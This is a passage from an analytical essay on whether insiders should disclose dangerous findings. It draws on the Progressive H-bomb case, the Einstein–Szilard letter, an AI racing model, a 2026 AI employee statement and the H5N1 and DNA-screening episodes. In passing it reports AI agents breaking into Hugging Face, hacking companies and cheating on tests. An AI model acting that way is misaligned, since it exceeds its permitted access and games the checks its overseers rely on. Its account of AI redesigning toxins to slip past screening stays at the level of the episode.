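Smyth thought the most important secret came out at Hiroshima, when the world learned that an atomic bomb was possible. He thought neither his report nor espionage mattered much compared with the known principles and the certainty of success. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since people had accused him of helping the Soviet Union. Von Hippel's letter also gives a reason to doubt him about espionage. Soviet designers feared execution if their first test failed, so they tested a copy of the Nagasaki bomb before any design of their own. The stolen design must have mattered a good deal to them.

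Stalin's behaviour supports Smyth more strongly. Fuchs had told Moscow that the Americans planned to test a bomb in July 1945 and to use it on Japan if it worked. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's summary of David Holloway's history reports that Stalin and his ministers still failed to understand what the weapon would mean. After Nagasaki, Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. So an accurate secret report had much less effect on him than a demonstration. A rival may likewise learn less from an insider's warning that something dangerous is possible than from a product launch, particularly if the rival has no reason to trust the insider.

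### The "born secret" doctrine

In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman and six other scientists for a policy on releasing the project's remaining papers. They did not believe concealing scientific information could protect the country for long. They wrote that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it would weaken the United States disastrously in twenty.

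Congress was more cautious, and in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 it created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would do no harm. The 1954 Act kept the category. Since the definition does not depend on who produced the data, information about weapon design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". At the time of the Progressive case, the lawyer James Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government therefore did not have to show that any official had classified the information, or that anyone had leaked or stolen it.

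Most secrecy rules apply to people who have accepted access to secrets, such as agency employees. The Atomic Energy Act also applies to people who have used only public sources. It forbids anyone to disclose restricted data if they have reason to believe the disclosure will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

### Morland's article

In 1976 Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, published a book criticising the secrecy around the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. York admitted that he had left out one central technical fact. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and Vietnam veteran who describes himself as a nuclear weapons abolitionist (Morland 2005), read the book and decided to find that fact.

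Wellerstein reports in *From classified to commonplace* that Morland spent two years searching public sources, including children's encyclopedias, talking to former employees of the weapons laboratories, and trying out his ideas on physicists who had no access to classified information. Morland believed that official secrecy frightened people away from the subject and led them to leave decisions to experts. He thought they might stop deferring if an amateur could work out the greatest of nuclear secrets.

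*The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, agreed to publish the result. On 27 February 1979 its managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to verify its technical accuracy. They answered that a significant part of it was restricted data and offered to help rewrite that part so that the rest could appear. The magazine refused. On 7 March its lawyer told the department that the article would run unless a court intervened, and the government sued the next day.

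### The injunction and the balance of harms

The Secretary of State and the Secretary of Defense both swore that publication would help more countries acquire hydrogen bombs. The physicist Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, swore that the article described the essential design and that, to his knowledge, no public source did. Ray Kidder, who designed weapons at Livermore, disagreed. In his introduction to *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*, Morland says Kidder became the magazine's star witness. Bethe and Kidder both had inside knowledge, so a judge could not settle the question by deferring to insiders.

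On 26 March the federal judge Robert Warren forbade the magazine to publish the technical parts while the case continued. His opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), grants that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would need large industries and many skilled scientists to use it. But Warren thought the article might save a medium-sized country from wasting time on designs that would not work, and he noted that only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American success.

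The judge then reasoned that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct him. Nobody could correct the nuclear war he might help to bring about by wrongly letting it publish. He called this a "disparity of risk". Szilard had made a similar point in 1939 when he asked physicists for a delay in publication that journals could later end.

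An obvious weakness of Warren's argument is that it compares the worst outcomes without accounting for their likelihood. If mentioning annihilation were enough, a government could win almost any case. The magazine objected that the danger rested on conjecture and that the country was not at war. Warren's reasoning is more convincing when combined with his other finding, that the deleted passages would add little to public debate. If censorship deprives citizens of very little, even a small risk of catastrophe may justify it.

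The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, denied that withholding the article would do little harm. He argued that national security depends on informed debate and that the article would show how ineffective official secrecy was. The debate over whether to build the hydrogen bomb gives him some support. Officials kept the public from learning that the programme would slow the production of atomic bombs, or that American cities were more exposed to such weapons than Soviet cities were. Wellerstein adds that a gag order on "technical information" was hard to confine to technical matters. Voters could certainly have used those facts, but they were facts about policy, and someone could have published them without explaining how the weapon worked. Knoll's best remaining argument was that only publication could prove that the secret was so easy to find, though a closed demonstration to independent scientists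 might have proved much the same.

That was close to what the Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, wanted. Although it had long argued over government secrecy, it opposed publication and warned the magazine that the article could damage both press freedom and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It urged the parties to settle out of court, and Warren offered them a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) reported that the magazine's editors rejected the offer because they considered their right to publish non-negotiable.

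The Federation next proposed that the court have the scientists jointly write down where they agreed and disagreed. Warren had already declined to appoint his own expert witnesses because he expected them only to add more opinions. A joint memorandum might still have narrowed the dispute between Bethe and Kidder, and the assessment of the risk depended on which of them was right.

### How the case collapsed

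The defence soon found that two classified weapons reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for years. Officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one report contained all the concepts the government called the essential secret. The government removed the reports, and in June Warren refused to lift his injunction. He ruled that an accidental release did not put information in the public domain, and said that nobody could tell whether foreign agents had read the reports. The ruling may be sound law, but it is incomplete as a judgement of risk, because an injunction does nothing to stop a country that has already copied the document.

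By then other people were trying to show that the information was already public. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, physicists at the Argonne laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn about the case, the government classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. The magazine's history of the case, *Wrestling with Leviathan* (1979), counts more than 25 publications and broadcasts in the court record that had revealed at least part of what the government wanted to hide. Warren examined several of them and found only vague or speculative hints.

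The computer programmer Charles Hansen then wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against the *Daily Californian*, a student paper in Berkeley, but on 16 September the *Press Connection*, another Madison newspaper, printed the letter with a diagram. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the Justice Department dropped both cases the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. Because the government withdrew, no higher court ruled on the born secret doctrine, and it stayed in the statute.

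Neither side's predictions came true. Wellerstein reports that journalists at Morland's press conference were bored, that many opponents of nuclear weapons thought he had been rash, and that a former official of the US arms control agency saw no increase in public scrutiny. No more countries developed a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. This suggests that most countries lacked materials, factories and experience more than they lacked the idea, though it doesn't prove that the article was useless to weapons designers.

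### Public facts that add up to a secret

The government argued that harmless facts can become dangerous once someone puts them together. Tolman's committee had the same worry in 1945 and advised giving each reviewer only the relevant part of the secret declassification guide, because the whole guide would reveal the overall shape of the project. The Smyth Report was more vulnerable to this problem. Checking a text paragraph by paragraph works well for finding a secret fact, but it can miss what the paragraphs reveal together, and the report's critics complained about exactly that kind of disclosure.

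Morland's article partly supports the government's position. His sources were available to anyone, yet Warren found no earlier public description that was both complete and correct. Selecting the right facts took skill, and Warren compared it to the work of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

How much such a synthesis helps depends on who reads it. Wellerstein replies that if one outsider without much scientific training could find the secret, a government with a nuclear programme could find it too, and nobody else could have used it. This reply is strong for hydrogen bombs but much weaker for a computer attack, or anything else a person can carry out with instructions alone, because the assembled instructions may remove the only real obstacle. Dana's second reader should therefore check her warning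 as a whole and compare it with what her company and colleagues have already made public.

But the doctrine the government built on this argument goes too far. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a writer may create a secret without knowing it, and the only reliable way to find out is to ask the officials who can then forbid publication. A narrower rule could require the government to show what a new combination of facts adds and who could use it.

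### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

Before March 1979, a foreign scientist who read Morland's article could not have been sure that a freelance journalist had guessed correctly, because public sources suggested several possible designs. By suing, the government indicated which was right, and Warren then confirmed the article's accuracy in a published opinion. In *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979), a selection of sworn statements that the magazine printed that May, one witness identifies particular lines as a rough description of the idea behind the first successful American hydrogen bombs. In his June opinion, Warren also named the concepts the government wanted to protect.

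In that opinion Warren quoted an appeals court, which had reasoned that readers treat a reporter's guess as uncertain but believe an official who is in a position to know. Warren used this to explain why newspaper speculation had not made the secret public. The same reasoning applies to the government's lawsuit and to his own findings.

The editors could reveal something even by explaining what they were forbidden to say. Knoll told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that he was not allowed to say whether an article in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* was accurate. He added that the magazine had thought the article important enough to submit as evidence, and that listeners could draw their own conclusions.

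While the order lasted, most people could not read Morland's article, so they learned from the lawsuit only that somebody had worked out a correct account from open sources. That still encouraged amateurs like Hansen, who now knew the problem could be solved and had a political reason to solve it.

Officials could instead have declined to comment and let the article appear among the other speculation. That would have put an accurate description in print, and a capable foreign laboratory might have recognised its value. In hindsight this still looks like the better choice, because the description was published within the year anyway, with a federal judge's assurance that it was correct. Officials could not have known that in February, and Day's request had forced them to respond. Refusing to check any such manuscript, accurate or not, would have revealed less.

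An AI company faces a similar choice if Dana goes public. If it sues her for writing that its model can break into a particular make of control software, attackers will reasonably conclude that the model can. If it has a firm policy of never commenting on such claims, attackers learn nothing from its silence, but water companies also can't tell whether to believe her.

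## Whether warning one's own government can speed up a race

An insider who fears what publication would reveal may decide to tell only her own government. In the summer of 1939, while he was still trying to stop physicists from publishing on fission, Leo Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter probably did much less to start the American bomb programme than people often suppose.

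### The Einstein–Szilard letter

In the letter, dated 2 August, Einstein and Szilard called it almost certain that physicists would soon set up a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium. They thought it "conceivable – though much less certain" that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs. A bomb carried by ship might destroy a whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. They advised Roosevelt to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help find money for experiments.

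Einstein and Szilard noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. They also noted that the physicist Carl von Weizsäcker, whose father was a senior German official, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium. Both facts suggested that Germany was interested in uranium, but neither showed that it had made any progress, and Einstein and Szilard did not claim that it had.

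The US government responded slowly. The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to Roosevelt on 11 October, after war had begun in Europe. A new uranium committee met ten days later. An army officer on the committee doubted that anyone could build an atomic bomb, but he was willing to authorise $6,000 for uranium and graphite. Einstein wrote twice more in spring 1940, but the committee still did not pursue a weapon vigorously.

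The stronger push came from Britain. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a bomb needed so little uranium-235 that an aircraft could carry it. By mid-1941 a British committee had concluded that such a bomb was feasible, and the physicist Mark Oliphant went to the United States to ask why nobody there was acting on the findings. Roosevelt authorised a full-scale programme in January 1942, a month after the United States entered the war.

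So the letter led to the committee and the $6,000, but to little of what followed. Fear of a German bomb contributed more, because Frisch and Peierls shared it. They told the British government that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon, and that the best defence was to be able to threaten Germany with one.

### Germany's programme and Szilard's petition

Germany's uranium programme began in April 1939, before Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt. In 1942 the German army gave up control of it after deciding that it would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war. Small groups went on building experimental reactors, none of which sustained a chain reaction. The American project employed more than 130,000 people and cost nearly $2 billion.

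In late 1944 an American intelligence team read captured German papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project only because he feared a German bomb, so he left, but almost nobody followed him. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail. He couldn't have known that when he warned Roosevelt in August 1939, and the warning was reasonable on the evidence he had. It seems more troubling that the American programme, which began partly out of fear of a German bomb, continued after the Americans learned that Germany had failed to build one.

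Szilard had helped alert the government to the possibility of an atomic bomb, but he had much less success when he later tried to restrain officials. In March 1945 he arranged another letter from Einstein, but Roosevelt died on 12 April before seeing it. In May he took his case to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, and failed to persuade him. In July, 70 scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge signed Szilard's petition, which asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before announcing surrender terms and giving Japan the chance to accept them. The petition never reached Truman, and the government kept it secret until the late 1950s.

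### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how news about rivals affects teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

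A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI first, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and µ is 2. Team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both keep full safety. A team that cut its safety by 0.02 would raise its chance of winning by 0.01, but it would also add a 2% risk of disaster to the half of all races it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.01 that cancels the gain. Neither team therefore has a reason to cut safety, and A wins safely.

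If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. Weaker teams take more risk because they would rarely win otherwise and have less to lose. Team A sets its safety level at 0.8 and team B at 0.6, and A wins with a 20% chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, A's safety level can be no higher than its lead, which is 0.4. If A chose a higher level, B could overtake it and still have some chance of a working AI. If A chooses exactly 0.4, B can draw level only by abandoning every precaution, which would make disaster certain. A therefore wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

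The last column of the table applies the same formulas to every possible pair of capabilities.

| What the teams know | Safety that A keeps | Risk of disaster for this pair | Average risk over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 0.8 | 20% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |

Learning about a rival does harm here because the rival turns out to be close. If B's capability were only 0.4, A would lead by 1.2 and could keep full safety once it knew this. Which level of information is safest also depends on how hostile the teams are and how much capability matters (µ). With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, the average risk is 56% when teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

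Later models qualify the result further. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that revealing capabilities leads teams to take more risk if they learn they are level, and less if they learn a rival is far ahead or far behind. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, found that when a team can win quickly, those that ignore safety tend to come first, which harms everyone. In a long race, they found, more regulation can leave society worse off.

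None of these results shows that a warning about danger is harmful. The teams in the 2013 model already know exactly how much risk they take when they cut safety. If they had underestimated it, an insider who told them so would give each team a reason to be more careful, since a disaster hurts the winner too. But the model fixes every team's capability in advance. A real government can respond to news of a rival by spending $2 billion, so the model may understate the harm such news can do.

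### "Situational Awareness" and "The Manhattan Trap"

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that AI systems would then automate AI research, and that the resulting superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He thought the American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could easily steal them. He expected the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and wanted it to. He also retold the story of the graphite measurement that Enrico Fermi withheld, as an example of secrecy that mattered.

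Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would give a country time to take safety precautions. The racing model supports him, since the leading team's safety rises with its lead. But in the model, the team behind cannot catch up by trying harder.

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission gave almost no evidence that the Chinese government was in such a race. Aschenbrenner had used the same comparison five months earlier, but the timing doesn't show that he influenced the commissioners. The US had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so officials already saw AI as a contest.

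Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, China would have strong reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it succeeded. A hurried project would also be more likely to lose control of what it built. Even if it kept control, a few officials would hold more power than a democracy could safely allow. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident the other will too.

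This is a good reply to anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's premises. It is weaker against an official who expects AI to be very useful but neither decisive nor uncontrollable, because that official sees much to gain and little danger. The reply also depends on each side being able to check on the other, since without that an American president who fully agreed with the paper might still race.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

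On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to slow frontier development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

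A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A launch-day copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a rough estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

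The signers needed much less courage than those of the 2024 right-to-warn letter. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The statement is therefore weaker evidence of what employees would say against their employers' wishes. It is still a notable admission from people whose companies profit from speed, and it revealed no training methods or test results.

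Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, objected to the soft wording. If engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, he argued, officials would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement was ambiguous but thought it had to be to attract so many signatures. However, an official could read "emerging risks" as anything from a few more break-ins to human extinction.

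### What officials did next

The US government was already reviewing new models when the statement appeared. President Trump had signed an order in June setting up a voluntary review, which began on 2 July, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026), so the statement can't have caused the order or the review. A week after the statement appeared, officials told companies that they would not publish the review's rules, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Some people in the industry feared that companies not briefed on the rules would not take part. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners asked Trump to release the rules.

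There is better evidence that the statement influenced state politicians. On 3 September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate to "pace the frontier", in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They adopted the employees' phrase, but cited as their reasons recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked companies and cheated on tests.

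Amodei publicly called for a slowdown on 12 September. Trump replied the next day that some guardrails might be possible, but that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, told the company leaders that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He also suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the September debate, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

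Trump's answer is what we would expect if warnings feed a race. But he already believed in the race, and nothing links the July statement to new spending or relaxed rules. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord did not provide the international tools that the signers of the July statement had asked for.

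Diplomacy moved somewhat closer to what they wanted. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says concern about catastrophic risk helped put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with Chinese president Xi Jinping. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing, and after the meeting Washington announced a dialogue on AI. Coxon, Amodei and the Hugging Face break-in had also had an effect by then, so nobody can say how much the July statement contributed. China also heard the warning addressed to Washington, and called the campaign for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026).

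### "Dangerous", "powerful" and "a rival is close"

A warning to a government can contain up to three messages: that a technology is dangerous, that it is powerful, and that a rival is close to having it. Einstein and Szilard conveyed all three, but were cautious about the third. Aschenbrenner conveyed all three forcefully. *Pacing the Frontier* put the danger first, but it also said that its signers' companies might soon automate AI research and that every country was under pressure not to slow down.

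An insider can nearly always leave out the message about a rival. She seldom knows much about Chinese laboratories, and her government has intelligence agencies to study them. The racing model suggests that this is also the message most likely to make others cut safety. Officials may still think about China if she leaves it out, as Trump's answer to Amodei showed, but she will not have given them weak evidence that they treat as strong.

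Describing a danger without revealing power is harder. Szilard couldn't have done it in 1939, because the danger of the bomb was its power. The same is true of Dana's finding about the water plants. But AI can also be dangerous because people have failed to control it. An insider can report that someone waived a promised test, or that the monitoring system misses most of what it should catch, without making the model sound more desirable. Pachocki came close to this in September when he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which quotes him, also notes that OpenAI had just released a model it advertised as a leap toward AGI. Companies advertise their models' power at launch, so an insider who mentions it may add little to what officials already believe.

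News of a powerful AI capability does not always speed up a race. Axios credits Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026, that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit long-hidden software flaws, with pushing the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that export controls then took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after finding that it had similar abilities. Here the evidence links what officials learned to what they did, but they restricted who could use the models and did not slow the companies' research.

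### Why an insider might tell the government anyway

The strongest reason for accepting the risk is that only a government can make every company slow down at once. A company that slows alone loses ground to less careful rivals, and the experts Nolan interviewed said the labs want a government-backed body to confirm that everyone is following the same rules. Sacks was right that company leaders set the pace and could agree to change it. But one of the OpenAI signers pointed out that an agreement among competitors to hold back may break antitrust law, and it would not bind a company that refused to join.

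A government could also merge the competitors into a national project, as Aschenbrenner expected. In the racing model, having fewer teams usually reduces the risk, but greater enmity raises it. With µ at 2 and every capability public, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 face an average risk of 45%, while two national projects with an enmity of 1 face 42%. Merging the companies therefore barely reduces the risk if enmity between the countries is twice what it was between the companies. Common safety rules seem a better request, because they leave the companies separate and do not threaten anyone abroad.

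The insider also has to consider who will receive the report. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the federal centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the vice president's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A technical expert at the centre may understand a warning and still pass it to people who want the launch to go ahead. That is a reason to send a copy to a state attorney general or a member of Congress where the law protects it, and to ask for something specific, such as a delay until an outside team has run the test.

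### Reporting to an international verifier

A body that answers to no single government would have less reason to turn a warning into a weapons programme. Niels Bohr wanted something like this in 1944. He urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, so that the three countries could agree on controls before a race began. They refused, and agreed to ensure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Negotiations over an international atomic authority failed after the war, partly because the Americans wanted inspections before they gave up their bombs and the Soviets wanted the bombs given up first. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened only in 1957, when three countries already had the bomb.

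The agency has since shown that an outsider may need to reveal little to a good verifier. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities, including one at Natanz. The group did not have to explain how to enrich uranium, because inspectors could go and look. They arrived six months later, which would be a long delay in AI, and they could enter only because Iran had signed a treaty that allowed it.

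For AI, a verifier could check how many chips a company is using, or whether an outside team ran a promised test. It should report whether each side is keeping to the agreement and reveal as little as possible about how capable anyone's models are. Otherwise it might tell two hostile countries that they are level, which in the racing model is the most dangerous thing they could learn. If it could reliably confirm that both sides were keeping their precautions, neither would need to cut its own for fear that the other had. That would make Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma much easier to escape.

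No international verifier exists yet. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI, but it summarises research and can't inspect laboratories. The federal trade secret immunity would not cover a report to the panel, and sending classified notes abroad could be a serious crime. Dana could not use an international verifier before her company's launch in three weeks, but she could tell the California Attorney General that someone had waived the outside test, without mentioning China.

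## From the bird flu papers of 2011 to AI-designed toxins

After choosing whom to warn, an insider still has to decide how much detail to give. Biologists argued over this in late 2011, when two teams of virologists wanted to publish papers on the bird flu virus H5N1. Each team had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. In nature H5N1 very rarely passed between people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. The true rate may be lower, because the figure leaves out infected people who never saw a doctor. The papers warned that the virus could become much more contagious, but also explained how the researchers had altered it.

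### The advice to publish conclusions without methods

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both. This committee of outside experts had no legal authority over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove key parts of the papers.

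The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) wanted the authors to keep their general conclusions, say more about the purpose of the work and its safety precautions, and leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never given such advice before. In 2005 it had supported open publication of research on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

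Board members argued that the conclusion was valuable without the methods. Until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and now governments could prepare. The conclusion alone may be enough for a minister deciding whether to buy vaccine. But a laboratory that tests sick poultry needs to know which genetic changes to look for, and an attacker would want the same list. If the papers were redacted, somebody would still have to get the details to the laboratories that needed them.

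*Science* asked the government for a "written, transparent plan" to supply the missing details to responsible scientists who requested them. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, called it essential for public health that researchers have full details of any analysis of flu viruses, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. Officials began work on such a system. In January 2012 nearly 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which they later extended, and both journals held the papers. Leo Szilard had wanted a similar delay in 1939, but he had needed the agreement of physicists in several countries, whereas in 2012 two journals could hold back both papers.

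### How redaction failed

On 16 and 17 February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva, including some who had worked on the studies and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security, then considered what restricted access would require. Someone would have to decide who qualified, deliver the details securely to laboratories around the world and make sure recipients kept them confidential. No organisation was ready to do this, and the participants did not think anyone could quickly set up a system under so many different national laws. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers and preferred full publication, after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public.

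Some participants also pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out the redacted details. If they were right, redaction would have stopped only less skilled readers, which would still have been useful but perhaps not enough to justify keeping the details from flu laboratories.

The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further scientific revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

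NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. One of the papers' authors had clarified how dangerous the altered virus was, and most members no longer thought that the papers would make misuse possible in the near term. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help laboratories monitor the virus. The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information and would cooperate less. This fear was reasonable, because countries where H5N1 circulates send virus samples to a WHO network and expect to benefit from the research, and the two teams had obtained their samples through that network. If the papers had been redacted, the countries that had supplied the virus might have had to apply to Washington for the results.

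Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp more bluntly that officials had discovered they "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the job. The board's later account supports him. When members asked in March about the promised system, officials said they had not yet found one, so the board had to choose whether to share the details with everyone or with no one.

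The six dissenters still thought Fouchier's paper would help someone misuse the research, and they doubted that laboratories could soon make much use of the mutations. But they and the majority agreed on the critical need for a way to share sensitive findings. If one had existed, the dissenters would probably have preferred it to full publication, and some of the majority might have too. The lower estimate of the danger also made full publication much easier to accept.

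The experiments were over and the papers written before the board's first review. On 29 March, the first day of the board's second meeting, the White House issued a policy meant to catch such problems earlier. It told agencies to review proposed and current federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for possible misuse. Similarly, before testing a model for a dangerous ability, an AI company could decide who will receive the result if the model has that ability. The White House policy did not settle the argument among biologists. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had served on the board, found in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

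In November 2012 the board set out four features of a flu study that may justify restricting what its authors publish:

1. The research creates a strain that could do substantial harm.
2. The harm could come soon.
3. Defences are missing or weak.
4. A person could misuse the findings with little extra information, using skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

The board treated these as matters of judgement and thought one feature could be serious enough to decide a case. It had flu in mind, but its list also works fairly well for the material held by Dana, the hypothetical AI tester. If "strain" is replaced with "attack", her logs have all four features while the water plants' control software remains vulnerable. They lose the third once the plants install a repair. The word "waived" in the launch schedule has none of the four.

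### The flaw in DNA screening

The next case was easier to handle in one respect, because a few dozen companies could remove the danger. Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from suppliers, which use software to check orders for known hazards. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the screening software might no longer recognise it.

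They took the problem to the suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whose software missed thousands of the redesigned versions. They also told a few trusted contacts, some in government. On Microsoft Research's podcast, Horvitz recalled that a White House biosecurity official had called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, meaning a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix. The team took its procedure from computer security, where researchers first report a flaw to those who can fix it and often set a deadline.

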